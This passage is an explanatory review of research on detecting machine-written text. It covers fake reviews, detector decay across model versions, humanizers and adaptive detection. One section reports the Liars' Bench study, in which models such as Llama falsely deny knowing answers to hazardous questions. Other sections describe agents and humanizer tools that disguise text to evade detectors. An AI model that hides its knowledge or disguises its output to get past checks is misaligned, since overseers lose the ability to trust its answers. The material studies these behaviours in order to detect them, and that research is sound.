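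The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They accepted 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the machine-written ones as real. Seven language models, including o1 itself, did no better on the same reviews and also tended to classify most of them as real.

The paper's subtitle calls such reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines", but the machines were general-purpose models asked to judge the reviews, and Meng and colleagues didn't train a detector. Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detectors missed very few machine-written passages, including reviews, so a program built for the task may still catch text that readers and chatbots misjudge. Those detectors might do worse on reviews with deliberate misspellings, but Meng and colleagues didn't test this. The machine reviews in their study averaged 66 words and the real ones 36, yet they found no significant difference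 in length or other countable features. With only 25 reviews of each kind, they could have missed a large difference.

The study also can't show whether anyone can recognise dishonesty. It contained no fake reviews by people and no honest reviews that a customer had polished with a chatbot, so a participant could have scored 100% just by recognising machine writing. Giorgi and colleagues' comparison of honest hotel reviews with fake ones written by ChatGPT has the same limitation.

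Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. Like Schuster and colleagues' fact-checking, this relies on evidence from outside the text. A purchase record can help show that a customer is genuine when their polished prose looks machine-made, and it makes invented reviews more expensive to post. But it can't show whether a real customer is describing the product honestly.

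### When the lie is the model's own

In these studies, a person decides what the model should write or which of its sentences to publish. Language models can also produce statements that conflict with what they otherwise assert. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as lying when it asserts something it believes to be false. The model's belief is defined as whatever it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition separates lies from ordinary mistakes.

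Some of these lies are impossible to detect from wording alone. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, and separate tests establish whether they do know. Llama 3.3 70B replied "I do not know the answer." in 78 cases where it was lying and 112 where it was honest. Because these replies are identical, no detector that reads only the reply can have a balanced accuracy above 50% on them.

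A detector could still score well on the dataset as a whole. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while many of its honest replies were not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge is enough to give an AUC of 0.92. A developer who saw only that figure might think the detector had learned to recognise lying, when it had learned to recognise denials of knowledge.

The dataset is part of a larger collection called Liars' Bench, which covers several kinds of lie by four models. Al Zami and colleagues report that the best detector on the whole collection was a language model given the full transcript. It failed on the denials, because judging them requires knowing what information the other model has.

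A judge that has only the text is more likely to detect deception when the content itself is wrong. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to identify the deceptive arguments. GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o mini, perhaps because it could answer more of the questions correctly. However, the researchers told the models which answers to defend, so the study didn't test deception that models produce without instruction.

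To tell the identical denials apart, Al Zami and colleagues measured how each model's internal activity differed between questions it could answer and questions nobody could, then used that difference to score each denial. The method separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, so someone who has only the text can't use it.

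## Does a detector trained on past models catch the next one?

A chatbot's writing habits can change much faster than a person's usually do, because its developer can replace the model behind it overnight. The new model may lack the habits that a detector learned from the old one. Pangram did well on seven unfamiliar models in its makers' own test, while OpenAI's GPT-2 detector did little better than chance on the models of 2025. Neither result shows how a detector's accuracy changes from one version of a model to the next.

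### The rise and fall of "delve"

The best-known sign of ChatGPT's early style was the word "delve". *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) counted it and 79 other suspect terms in more than 200,000 abstracts a year from the journal publisher MDPI. These are the shares of abstracts that contained five of the terms:

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
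| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| crucial | 3.3% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| enhance | 3.1% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| thus | 4.8% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

"Delve" and "crucial" peaked in 2024, while "enhance" and "underscore" were still rising a year later.

"Delve" may have become less common because authors started deleting it once it became notorious, or because newer models stopped producing it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, favour the first explanation, arguing that the best-known words began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024 and that new models would have caused a later drop. But Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and found that the newer models no longer produced "delve" and "intricate". Authors' caution can't explain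 that difference, because every model started from the same abstracts. Both causes probably contributed. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) reports that far more style words rose and then fell in use in 2022–2025 than in any earlier three-year period it examined, but leaves both explanations open.

The use of less conspicuous words also changes. Most of the models Geng and colleagues tested strongly favoured "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano did not. In real abstracts, the word's frequency rose sharply and then fell almost back to its old trend. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports a similar change in Korean abstracts. The words now becoming less common are mostly those a 2024 model overused, and the words still becoming more common are those 2026 models produce. A word list compiled in 2024 would therefore underestimate the amount of machine-assisted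 writing in 2026.

Punctuation can change even faster. In *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), twelve models wrote essays on everyday topics, in most cases about 10,000 words per model. GPT-4o used 4.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 and GPT-5.4 only 1.4. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. A detector that counted em dashes as a sign of machine writing would have worked quite well on GPT-4.1, but would have tended to classify GPT-5.4, released less than a year later, as human. The rate also changed with the prompt, falling from 9.1 to 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 when Freeburg asked for plain prose without headings or lists and didn't mention dashes.

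These habits can change quickly because they come largely from the last stages of training. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence that training on human preferences is a main source of overused words. Developers can redo that stage without training a new base model.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that 20 words that models favour rose from a combined 0.24% of all words in arXiv abstracts in 2015 to 0.55% in 2025. Machine style therefore does not appear to be disappearing, and a detector that weighs hundreds of features might keep working even if a few stop being useful.

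### The same abstracts, rewritten by 23 versions

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the most thorough test of this question in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, divided equally among health, life, physical and social sciences, and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, with release dates from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then expanded it into a new abstract.

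The researchers converted quotation marks, dashes and other typography to the same plain characters in the human and machine texts, which removed one likely source of artefacts. For each detector, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, then tested it on 791 other papers. They set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts from the same journal. All results are averages over ten random splits of the papers.

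What varied was which versions supplied the training rewrites. Four scenarios represent ways of maintaining a detector:

| Scenario | Training rewrites came from | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The version the detector will judge | Median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | That version and the company's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | The company's earlier versions | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
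| Frozen | The company's earliest version in the study | Varied widely between companies |

The third scenario is the usual one in practice, because people start using a new model before anyone has retrained a detector on it. Detectors usually did well in this scenario. The median detection rate for the 18 better versions was 95.4%, and a detector trained on Meta's older models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4, despite its new architecture. The rate fell to 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta version in the study.

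A detector trained on GPT-5's own rewrites caught practically all of them, and one trained on Muse-Glimmer's caught 97.4%, at the same false positive rate. The rewrites could still be told apart from human writing, so the older detectors failed because their boundaries were in the wrong place. Loosening the threshold helps only partly. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors trained on past versions caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

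Detection recovered quickly once GPT-5's text was available for training. A detector trained on seven earlier versions, including GPT-5, caught 85.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5.1, which was released three months after GPT-5. If each version supplied an equal share, GPT-5 would have contributed only about 450 of the 3,164 training rewrites.

A real detector would be better prepared for Muse-Glimmer than the 3.8% suggests. The detector behind that figure had trained only on three Llama models. Muse-Glimmer belongs to a different family of Meta models and came out 16 months after the newest of the three. A detector trained on all 22 earlier versions from the three companies caught 42.5%, which is still less than half. With GPT-5, though, a detector trained on the 11 versions released before it, from all three companies, caught 26.7%, almost exactly the same as one trained on OpenAI's versions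 alone.

Nakajima and Mizuno checked whether the collapses came from their choice of detector or prompt. After training on past versions, a much simpler detector that used only how often each word appears in human and machine sentences caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Detection also collapsed at both versions with two one-step prompts, tried on about 500 abstracts, with detection rates between 5.8% and 15.3%. One of these prompts asked the model only to improve clarity and coherence, which is probably closer to what many scientists ask for. With that prompt, even detectors trained on the version they judged caught a median of only 75.9%. Some of that drop came from the smaller training set, since the original prompt gave 97.3% at the same scale.

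### Detectors also miss older models

A detector trained on one version of a language model often misses text from another, whether newer or older. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector on each of 23 model versions and tested it on all 23. They compared 104 pairs of versions from the same company with different release dates. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer one's rewrites, and in 41, the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older one's. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, and detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI versions, all called GPT-5.6, caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. If GPT-5.6 were simply more human-like than GPT-4, detectors trained on it should catch GPT-4's rewrites easily, so the two must differ from human writing in different ways.

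Some writers keep using an older language model after a new one comes out. A journal that retrains its detector only on the latest model could start missing text from the older one.

Models of the same age from different companies were often more alike. The detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, which Meta released within weeks of that version. Whether a detector missed a text depended as much on its training data as on the new model. Pudasaini and colleagues' two detectors likewise missed very different shares of GPT-5.2's texts.

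To see whether vocabulary could explain where detection carried over, Nakajima and Mizuno calculated how far apart each pair of versions was in its choice of words. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two sets of word frequencies, *p* and *q*, with their average, *m*:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The sums cover every word. The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two texts have no words in common.

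Suppose two models use only the words "delve" and "explore". Model A uses "delve" 75% of the time and "explore" 25%, and model B does the opposite. The average is 50% for each word. For model A, the sum is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), or 0.439 − 0.25, which is about 0.19. The sum for model B is the same, so the JSD, which is the average of the two sums, is also about 0.19. If A used only "delve" and B only "explore", the JSD would be 1.

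Across the 253 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between the JSD and the share of rewrites caught, averaged over both directions, was −0.85. (At −1, detection would drop with every increase in the JSD.) The pairs involve only 23 versions and so aren't independent, but when the researchers shuffled the version labels 10,000 times, they never got a correlation that strong. The correlation was still −0.79 after they adjusted for the time between releases, so the JSD isn't just a stand-in for age. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that detectors trained on past versions mostly missed, were also the two furthest in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

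Nakajima and Mizuno caution that the association doesn't establish causation. Two models with different vocabularies probably also differ in sentence structure, and a RoBERTa network can use either. The word-frequency detector's failure is stronger evidence that vocabulary matters, because that detector had little else to use. A change in favoured words is enough to make a word-based detector fail, but it may not be the main reason the neural detectors failed.

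The researchers suggest using the JSD as an early warning because it requires only a sample of the new model's text. It could help an institution decide which releases deserve attention. But anyone with such a sample could also run the existing detector on it and count the misses directly.

### What retraining restores and what it costs

Nakajima and Mizuno compared two ways an institution could combine what it collects from every release. The first runs 23 detectors side by side, each trained on rewrites from one version, and flags an abstract if any detector does. The second trains a single pooled detector on rewrites from all 23 versions.

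The first approach accumulates false alarms. Each detector wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts, so if their mistakes were independent, the 23 detectors would together flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. They actually flagged 11.9%, because their mistakes partly overlapped. The researchers also tried a stricter threshold for the 23 detectors, chosen to keep their combined false-alarm rate near 1%.

| Approach | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
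|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, threshold set for the whole group | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |

The pooled detector did well on most versions, with a median miss rate of 2.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though about 140 of that model's rewrites were in its training data. Adding more training examples did not help. Pooled detectors trained on every available rewrite missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and the results became erratic, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on which papers were in the training set.

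The stricter group of 23 looks like the best compromise, since it missed half as many Muse-Glimmer rewrites as the pooled detector, with almost the same number of false alarms. It also takes the most work to maintain, because each new version needs its own detector and a new threshold for the whole group, and these three companies released 23 versions in 38 months. A real screening service would have to cover other companies' models too.

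### Pangram's misses by version

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, a detector that journals and conferences use, on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each version. It wrongly flagged one human abstract, a rate of 0.02%, which supports the company's claim that false positives are very rare.

Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human-written and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Averaged over all 23 versions, it missed about a third of the rewrites. This count favours Pangram, because it doesn't treat rewrites labelled "AI-assisted" as misses. Jabarian and Imas had found miss rates of under 3% for Pangram, but their models wrote new passages in six genres, whereas these rewrote scientific abstracts from a list of the original's main points. Epoch AI also found that Pangram did worst on scientific writing.

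Miss rates had no significant relation to a version's release date, so the pattern doesn't look like detectors becoming outdated. Pangram missed GPT-5's text least, although detectors trained on past versions mostly missed it. GPT-5 had been out for a year when the test was run, so the company may have trained Pangram on its text. Muse-Glimmer was only weeks old, so Pangram may not have had any of its text. These are guesses, because the company doesn't disclose its training data.

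Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, after the researchers had finished, so the figures may not apply to its successor. But organisations used that version to make decisions. The position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened submissions with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 of them, 18.4% of the total, without review. If these abstracts are a fair guide, an author's chance of being caught depended heavily on which model they had used, and also on their field. Pangram missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

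### Smaller changes in other tests

The results are milder in *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark. It tested 14 detectors on 29 model versions from seven families, using news, stories, medical answers, social media posts and academic writing. The table gives the AUC of two of the detectors: Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities, and RADAR, a trained network.

| Change of version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
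|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 to April 2024 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet, February to October 2024 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku, March to October 2024 | 0.91 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

Most of these changes are a few points, and some are improvements, so Yu and colleagues' conclusion that all 14 detectors struggle as models evolve seems too strong. The exception is the update to Claude Haiku, which hurt many of the detectors. On academic writing, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.46. But RADAR's rose from 0.67 to 0.82 on the same texts, so the new Haiku's writing still differed detectably from human writing.

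AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, RADAR had an AUC of 0.90 on Llama 4's rewrites but caught only 17% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Most of the detectors in *EvoBench* started with lower AUCs, so some may have been of little use even before the language model changed.

Yu and colleagues recommend adding the first version of each model family to a detector's training data, to avoid frequent retraining. In their test, this raised one detector's AUC from about 0.81 to 0.86 on later versions of GPT-4, but by only about one point on later versions of GPT-4o. Nakajima and Mizuno's frozen detectors show that this strategy can work for one model family and fail for another. The detector trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. The one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6%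 of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. *EvoBench* came out before GPT-5, so it couldn't have shown this failure.

More training data can make a detector worse on later models. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a detector on an older collection, and gave one copy many extra texts, including some disguised to evade detection. The extra texts raised the detector's AUC from 0.84 to 0.98 on new texts from the same collection, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.81 on text from *EvoBench*'s versions of GPT-4o, which neither copy had trained on.

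Detectors can sometimes catch a new model from an unfamiliar company. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors*, Alshammari and Rao (2025) ran 49 answers from DeepSeek-V3 through six detectors in March 2025, about three months after the model came out. GPTZero, Copyleaks and QuillBot gave these answers average machine scores of 98% to 100%, and scored human answers near zero. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector averaged 8% on the DeepSeek answers, and a free tool called AI Text Classifier averaged 3%. The sample is small, but the effect is too large to be due to chance. Either DeepSeek's style resembled that of models the three successful products could already detect, or their makers had updated them within those three months.

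### Text that a model doesn't write from left to right

So far, all these models write one token after another. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest and predicts those again, until no blanks are left. Many detectors rely on how predictable each word is from the words before it, so text generated this way might evade them.

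*Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compared the diffusion model LLaDA with LLaMA, an ordinary model of similar size. Each model rephrased 500 arXiv abstracts and wrote new abstracts from the titles alone. The researchers measured each text's burstiness, or how much its sentence lengths vary, and used GPT-2 to calculate its perplexity. Low perplexity usually suggests machine writing.

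| Text | Perplexity | Burstiness |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 43.0 | 0.33 |
| Rephrased by LLaMA | 18.4 | 0.24 |
| Rephrased by LLaDA | 44.6 | 0.25 |
| Written from the title by LLaMA | 25.3 | 0.31 |
| Written from the title by LLaDA | 17.3 | 0.18 |

A perplexity detector would probably miss LLaDA's rephrased abstracts. But when LLaDA wrote from a title, its text was the most predictable of all, so diffusion doesn't by itself make text look human. LLaDA's rephrasings kept more of the human author's wording than LLaMA's did, which may be why their perplexity looks human.

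Tarım and Onan's figures contradict their claim that LLaDA closely mimics human burstiness. LLaDA was barely closer to the human average than LLaMA when rephrasing, and much further from it when writing from a title. Their claim that existing detectors often miss LLaDA's text is only a prediction, because they didn't run any. A detector trained on LLaDA's text might catch it easily, as happened with GPT-5.

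### Gradual or sudden?

Machine style changes gradually in published writing, because authors adopt new models at different times and edit the models' output. But a detector's performance on successive models seems to decline mostly in sudden drops. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, it mostly held up from one version to the next but collapsed at two of 20 releases. *EvoBench* shows mostly smaller losses, though many of its detectors got much worse when Claude Haiku was updated. A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works.

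It is much less certain how often such collapses will happen. Two cases from three companies are too few to estimate a rate, and the study included no models from Anthropic or Google. All of its texts were English abstracts from one journal, written or rewritten to suit that journal's style. The detectors were trained on the same kind of abstract they later classified, which should have made their task easier than in ordinary use. But each had only a few thousand training examples, far fewer than a commercial product has.

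The study also concerns honest text, since every rewrite was an attempt to restate a real paper's findings. A detector that missed one had failed to identify its writer, but it had not missed a falsehood. The collapses are therefore not evidence about whether cues to human lying become less reliable over time. They would still affect a review site that treats machine style as a warning sign of fake reviews, because fake reviews written with a new model might go undetected until the site updated its detector.

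Checking a detector only at fixed intervals is risky because its performance can drop suddenly. Suppose that every May a journal had tested a detector trained on OpenAI's earlier models. The detector would have passed in May 2025, since it still caught most of the text from GPT-4.1, the newest version at the time. GPT-5 came out that August, and the journal could have gone nine months without noticing that the detector was missing about three in four of GPT-5's rewrites.

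## Can detectors adapt to disguised text and changing human writing?

When older detectors missed a new model's text, retraining them on that text usually fixed the problem, so something in its style still separated it from human writing. Supporters of the most optimistic view of detection build on this finding. They accept that no particular style cue will last, but argue that machine text has some recognisable style at any given time, and that a detector can find it by learning from the unlabelled texts people are submitting now. Researchers call this method test-time adaptation. Ren and colleagues published the main experiments on it in June 2026.

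### The detector moves first

Once a company releases a detector, users can keep revising a text and rechecking it until it passes, while the detector stays the same. To retrain the detector, the company needs labelled examples of disguised text, but it doesn't know who wrote the texts that users submit. After it retrains, users can repeat the process on the new version. A new language model creates much the same problem, even if nobody is trying to evade the detector.

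This disadvantage can be large when machine text has been through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites it to pass as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write new versions of 642 published abstracts, then ran them through one commercial humanizer. Before humanizing, Pangram missed 14% to 19% of the machine versions and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%, depending on the abstracts' age. Afterwards, both missed at least 96%.

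Pangram also flagged between 64% and 80% of the versions in which Gemini had only improved an existing abstract. It was therefore far more likely to flag a scientist who had a chatbot polish an abstract than one who had it write the whole abstract and then used the humanizer. (The instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so lighter polishing might raise fewer flags.)

Some disguises are much less effective. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model lightly paraphrased ChatGPT's answers, and every detector recognised the paraphrases at least as well as the originals. Heavier rewriting lowered the most vulnerable detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

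### What a hundred apologies reveal

Ren and colleagues' argument depends on AI repeating the same wording for different users. They cite a New York Times story about two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. Unusually many of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which suggested that many students had used AI to write their apologies too.

Suppose 1% of students' apologies in earlier years contained the phrase, and 31 of this year's 100 do. A single apology with the phrase is weak evidence of a chatbot, because people sometimes write it themselves. A detector trained before the current chatbot came out would not have learned to associate the phrase with machine-written text. But if the students had written all 100 apologies themselves, about one should have contained the phrase. A shared chatbot is a likely explanation for the other 30.

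The professors need a good idea of how students normally write, but they don't need a confirmed example of the chatbot's writing. However, they can tell from the batch only that many apologies have something in common. The pattern would look the same if the students had copied a template from a website.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Ren and colleagues' main method, positive-unlabelled learning, applies this reasoning to everything a neural network can measure in a text. "Positive" refers to the one class with known examples, which is human writing in most of their tests. With invented numbers, it works like this:

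1. The developer collects 1,000 texts that people certainly wrote, and an unlabelled batch of 1,000 texts that users have submitted.
2. The network learns to separate the known human texts from the batch. It can't do so perfectly, because the batch contains human texts too.
3. The developer estimates how much of the batch is human by looking only at the most human-looking scores. If 20% of known human texts score above some high level but only 8% of the batch does, the human share is about 8/20, or 40%. This assumes that almost no machine text scores that high.
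4. The developer sets aside the 400 most human-looking texts in the batch, treats the other 600 as machine-written and retrains the network on them and the known human texts.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, so that better scores lead to a better estimate and a better estimate leads to better training labels.

A short proof explains why this can work without labels for the machine text. Let *h* be the share of the batch that people wrote, and *m* the share of the batch's machine texts that a detector wrongly clears. If the detector clears every known human text, and the batch's human texts are of the same kind, it will clear those as well. Then

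share of the batch labelled human = h + (1 − h) × m

The developer can't change *h*, so among detectors that label all the known human texts as human, the one that labels the smallest share of the batch human must miss no machine texts (*m* = 0). If *h* is 40%, a detector that misses a tenth of the machine texts labels 46% of the batch human, while a perfect detector labels 40%. The developer can choose the second detector without knowing *h* because it labels fewer texts human.

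The proof assumes that some detector can separate human from machine writing, which is impossible if the two overlap too much. It also assumes that the known human texts resemble the human texts in the batch. If they don't, the method will tend to treat unfamiliar human writing as machine text.

### Disguised abstracts

In the first test, Ren and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b rewrite arXiv abstracts from 2020, and an AI agent found ways to disguise the rewrites from particular detectors. Pangram caught 96.0% of the ordinary rewrites but only 27.0% of the disguised ones, counting a verdict of "AI-assisted" as half a catch. The adaptive method caught 93.3%.

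These last two figures aren't directly comparable. Pangram judged whole abstracts, and its reported accuracy implies that it flagged no human-written ones. The adaptive method judged single sentences, which is harder, but it also raised many more false alarms.

It is fairer to compare the adaptive detector with a fixed one built on the same small neural network. Before each of the contest's three rounds, the fixed detector trained on the earlier disguises. In the last round it caught 49.2% of the disguised sentences, while the adaptive detector caught 99%. Their overall accuracies imply that each wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. The unlabelled batch therefore greatly improved detection, but a 10% false positive rate would be too high for accusing anyone based on one sentence. Ren and colleagues didn't tune either detector to the 1% false positive rate used in stricter studies.

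The comparison also favored the adaptive detector, which retrained before the test on a batch containing the newest disguise, whereas the fixed detector faced a disguise made specifically to defeat it. When the adaptive detector received no fresh texts, the agent could defeat it too. Its advantage comes from updating in time, so a service that updated once a week could be vulnerable to a new disguise for up to a week. But evading detection did become harder as the contest went on. The agent needed about 10 attempts to get past Pangram and 35 to get past the last fixed detector.

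One possible flaw is that the detectors recognized the disguised abstracts by their mistakes. Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check 100 abstracts for added or missing information and found little relation between these errors and the detectors' verdicts.

Three-quarters of the sentences in the unlabelled training batches were machine-written, a much higher share than most teachers or editors would expect to receive. When the researchers varied the mix, the adaptive detector did much better than the fixed one even when the batches contained relatively few disguised sentences. They also tried updating the network as texts arrived in small groups, by training it to predict hidden words in the new texts, which requires no labels. This also improved detection of disguised text, in a stream where half of the text was machine-written.

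### New models and new subjects

The second test used text from five language models. A fixed detector trained on Llama 3.3's rewrites caught 55% of the sentences by gpt-oss-120b. When an adaptive detector's unlabelled batch included text from the new model, it did about as well as a detector trained on labelled examples of that text.

Pangram's results on GPT-5.4 show the delay that adaptation is meant to avoid. Soon after the model's release in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 abstracts, and Pangram labelled only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram did much better after an update in May. Around the time of the first test, however, the company had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues couldn't explain the discrepancy, but suggest that the length of the texts or their prompt may be responsible. They didn't run their own method on GPT-5.4,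 so the two detectors can't be compared directly on that model.

Adapting a detector to one new model does little to help it detect the next. ConDA, an older method that Ren and colleagues modified to learn from incoming texts, did well on the model whose texts were in its unlabelled batch but poorly on other unfamiliar models. Adaptation can also make detection slightly worse when the fixed detector already works well. On RAID, a large public benchmark, the fixed detector caught at least 98% of machine-written texts under each of ten simple alterations. The adaptive detector did slightly worse on nine of them, though it raised the detection rate on an eleventh alteration from 60% to 100%.

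The weakest results came when the type of text changed. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on one type from RAID, such as books, and tested them on another, such as scientific abstracts. The fixed detectors wrongly flagged 76% to 90% of the human texts. The adaptive detectors wrongly flagged about a third in three of the five tests, but 86% or 87% in the other two. The adaptive detectors did better on average, as the paper says, but both kinds wrongly flagged too many human texts to be usable. The high error rates were partly due to training sets that contained far more machine text than human text. The adaptive detectors' unlabelled human texts also came from the old type, so the batch contained no human writing of the new type.

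### A decade without chatbots

Human writing also changes, but this is harder to test because nobody can be sure whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text from 2025. Ren and colleagues therefore treated 2010 as the year chatbots arrived. They gave the fixed detectors human abstracts from that year and tested them on abstracts up to 2020, nearly all of which people must have written.

This test reversed the roles of the two classes. The known texts were machine-written, since a developer can always generate more. The unlabelled batch mixed human and machine text from the year of the test. One version of the adaptive detector also received labelled human text from 2010. The table shows the share of human sentences that each detector wrongly flagged.

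| Detector | Abstracts from 2010 | Abstracts from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Adaptive | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Adaptive, with labelled human text from 2010 | 8.9% | 14.1% |

The fixed detector's false alarms nearly doubled in ten years. Adding labelled human text from 2010 helped slightly at first but made results worse by 2020. A widely used method that estimates the share of machine text in a collection from its word frequencies also became less accurate on newer text. After training on text from 2010, it estimated that 2.3% of sentences in that year's abstracts were machine-written, and 15.1% of those from 2020. The true figure for both years is close to zero. The mix of fields on arXiv also changed during the decade, which may explain some of the decline in accuracy.

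Drift of this kind could inflate estimates of how much people use chatbots. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on 2020 text and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The fixed detectors estimated an increase in machine writing more than three times as large as the adaptive detector did. Nobody knows the true figure, though Pangram's estimate was close to the lower one.

However, the adaptive detector in this test missed more machine text than the fixed ones did. A detector that tends to label text as human will raise fewer false alarms but also find less machine writing, so the adaptive detector's low estimate for 2025 could be partly an undercount.

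### Fingerprints over several texts

There is also evidence that machine text keeps a detectable style when it is disguised. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) used a detector called StyleDetect, which compares a suspect text with 100 known machine texts. It does this with a neural network trained to recognise whether two texts have the same human author. On Reddit comments from models tuned to evade another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.65 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing, while StyleDetect's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

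StyleDetect averaged 0.95 across all the disguises tested. It had an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT because its 100 examples came from the undisguised versions of the same models. But another detector, which had the same examples but compared meaning instead of style, averaged only 0.73, so the examples alone don't explain the result. The disguises largely changed how predictable individual words were, while the broader style remained.

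The researchers then built a disguise that was harder to detect. Given only one text, every detector they tried, including StyleDetect, failed to detect it. With more texts from the same source, the difference between disguised and human writing became detectable again. Five blog posts were enough to detect it, but Reddit comments remained hard to detect even in groups of 50.

This fits Chakraborty and colleagues' point that small differences add up over several texts from one source. If disguised texts score only 0.2 standard deviations higher than human ones on some detector, a random disguised text will outscore a random human one 56% of the time. If the scores are independent, the average of five disguised texts will outscore the average of five human ones 62% of the time, and with 50 of each, 84% of the time.

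Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that many institutions already hold several texts by the same person. Schools keep students' earlier essays, conferences have all of a reviewer's reports, and review sites have each account's history. Having several texts helps most with accounts that post only machine text. A student who used a chatbot for one essay out of ten would be much harder to catch, because the other nine essays would weaken the evidence.

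### Adding a model without starting again

A developer who does have labelled text from a new model can retrain the detector on old and new text together, but this is slow, and sometimes impossible if licences or privacy rules prevented the developer from keeping the old texts. Training only on the new text can make the detector worse at recognising text from older models. *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2024) tested existing remedies for this on academic writing and found that they helped somewhat, but did not work as well as training on text from all the models together.

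Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, offer a faster method called RidgeFT. Its task is to name the source of a text, choosing between people and several language models. A neural network learns from the first few sources to turn each text into a list of numbers, and the developer then freezes it. For each source, the developer keeps only summary totals of those numbers and can delete the texts. When a new model appears, the developer adds its totals and recalculates the final weights, *W*, from one equation:

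W = (A + λI)⁻¹B

Here *A* contains how the numbers vary together across all the sources, *B* contains their totals for each source, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Because the network never changes, learning to recognize a new model's text can't change what the network computes for text from the old ones.

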